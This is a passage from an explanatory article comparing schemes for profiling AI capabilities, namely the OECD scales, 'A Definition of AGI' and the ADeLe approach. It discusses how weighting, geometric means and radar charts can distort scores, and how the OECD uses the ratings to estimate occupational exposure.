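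The OECD admits that its scales are inconsistent, since some compare AI with average people and others with experts. "A Definition of AGI" sets a higher standard than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. A score of 100% requires mastery of everything tested, including calculus, several branches of history and musical judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues say this goes beyond having a college degree. Many graduates would presumably fall short of 100%, so GPT-5's 57% doesn't mean it had 57% of a typical graduate's ability.

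Human norms also stop being useful once models outperform the best people. A model that beats everyone in the sample gets the top rank, and so does a later model that is far better. The OECD may extend its scales to abilities that people don't have, but for now the scales end at human level.

### How quickly the ratings age

The OECD's experts rated AI's problem solving at level 2 partly because language models hallucinated and gave brittle answers. They thought the preview of OpenAI's o1, one of the first reasoning models, still had these problems. Two years later, Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the newest models are still much worse than people at parts of many tasks, but no longer because of simple errors or hallucinations. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the very hard mathematics problems of FrontierMath Tier 4.

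An updated profile would probably rise more for some capabilities than for others. Astra scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which 吴 describes as closer to real office work. None of these results involves robots, so the rating for manipulation could still be right.

The OECD expected the ratings to go out of date and planned a first update for the beginning of 2026, monthly surveys of an expert panel, and work on new tests from 2027. It also separates the scales from the ratings, so the description of a level stays usable after a rating is out of date. For example, level 4 in memory requires a system to learn step by step from its interactions with the world and notice gaps in its own knowledge, and anyone can ask whether a new agent does this. The tasks in "A Definition of AGI" can also be applied to new systems. In both cases, though, someone has to redo the rating by hand, whereas the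 Epoch Capabilities Index can add a new model as soon as the model has enough benchmark scores.

Expert judgement is also less consistent than a single published level suggests. Cohn and Hernández-Orallo had four students in AI-related fields classify 36 AI tests on 18 features, with discussions during the process to refine the instructions. The raters mostly agreed on practical matters, such as whether scoring was automatic. They failed to agree for between a third and a half of the tests on a few other questions, such as whether a test measured a capability or only performance on a task. The OECD's experts were more senior, but they had to answer the same kind of question.

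### Adding the profile up again

The best-known result of "A Definition of AGI" is its total of 57%, which reintroduces the problem of the single average. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero for storing memories. The total would hide that the system was like a person with amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile and describe equal weights as one reasonable choice among several.

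The choice of weights affects the score considerably. GPT-5 would score 50% if each of the three memory abilities counted double, and 66% if general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics did. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the scheme with fixing its list of abilities in advance, so that nobody can declare success by picking the ones a system is good at. It adds that the weights and the adaptation of human tests to AI are still discretionary, and that evaluators should disclose those choices.

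Hendrycks and colleagues also compare intelligence to an engine that is only as powerful as its weakest part allows. Adding up the points contradicts this comparison, because a high score in mathematics makes up for a low score in memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the scores with a geometric mean, which falls sharply if any part is low. GPT-4 had full marks for four of the five parts of general knowledge and zero for culture. Its ordinary average was 80%, and its geometric mean was 6.3%.

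The 6.3% depends heavily on how zeros are handled. The geometric mean of any list containing a zero is zero, so the calculation must have replaced GPT-4's zero with a small number. A replacement of 0.0001% reproduces the published figure, but with 1% GPT-4 would have scored about 40%. GPT-5 also has a zero, for storing memories, so its geometric mean over the ten abilities would be about 15% with the smaller replacement and 39% with the larger one. A low geometric mean is a good warning that an ability is missing, but a reader learns more from seeing the zero.

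### Radar charts

Developers and researchers often draw profiles as radar charts. Each ability has a spoke, a point on the spoke marks the score, and lines join the points into a shape. If the scores are levels on a common scale, the shape shows what a system is good at. But the scores are often accuracies on different benchmarks, and then the shape also depends on how hard each benchmark is.

Suppose a model has an ability of 3 in both mathematics and law, and its chance of success follows a logistic curve with a steepness of 1. If the mathematics items are all at level 2 and the law items at level 4, it will score 73% in mathematics and 27% in law, so the chart will make it look much better at mathematics. Replacing the mathematics benchmark with one at level 4 would make the two spokes equal, although the model hasn't changed. Real benchmarks differ even more in difficulty. DeepSeek's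 14-billion-parameter model did very well on GSM8K and very badly on OlymMATH Hard, so its mathematics spoke could be almost full or almost empty, depending on the benchmark.

The radar chart also distorts the results, because people tend to notice the area of the shape, which grows with the square of the scores. GPT-5's total in "A Definition of AGI" is about twice GPT-4's, but on a radar chart with the abilities in the order of the table above, GPT-5's shape would have almost four times the area. The area also depends on the order of the spokes. With six spokes, three at 100% and three at 20%, it is about twice as large when the high scores are next to each other as when they alternate with the low ones.

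Readers can still use a radar chart to compare two models fairly on one spoke, because both models took the same items. Comparing one spoke with another can mislead them, because one benchmark may be harder than the other. Adding human scores to the chart helps, since a hard benchmark will usually lower those too. A bar chart also helps, because it has no polygon whose area can be misread or whose shape depends on the order of the spokes.

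### What the simpler schemes are good for

The ADeLe Team argues that the schemes from Hendrycks and colleagues and from Google DeepMind can't predict or explain performance well because they lack general scales. This is plausible but untested. The team also says that the initial choice of abilities matters little if someone then builds predictive models on it. In principle, a researcher could annotate items for the abilities in any of the three schemes and test how well the annotations predict success. The two experts behind the OECD's metacognition scale have already annotated items from a few benchmarks.

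The team concedes that the OECD's approach is simpler and can be useful to policy makers. A government planning for care homes or schools needs to know about social interaction and robots as well as text, and some of these abilities have no adequate test. An expert rating is much better than leaving them out, because readers may assume that a missing ability doesn't matter. The level descriptions also use tasks that are easy to picture. For example, level 3 in memory is enough for summarising information or writing stories, and level 4 would be enough for household tasks or supporting elderly people.

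In 2026, the OECD used the indicators to compare AI's capabilities with what different occupations require. The smaller the gap, the more exposed the occupation is to AI. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* reports a gap of 2.0 for production work, 5.8 for legal work and 6.4 for community and social services. The OECD presents these as measures of potential exposure, not forecasts of job losses. Errors in the expert ratings carry over to these measures. For example, if the experts rate AI a level too low in language, every job that relies heavily on language will look less exposed than it is.

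A published list of abilities is also useful when a company announces a breakthrough. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both said that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society notes that neither named a definition or a test. With any of the three schemes, a sceptic could ask for Astra's results on each ability, starting with whether it retains what it learns from one week to the next.
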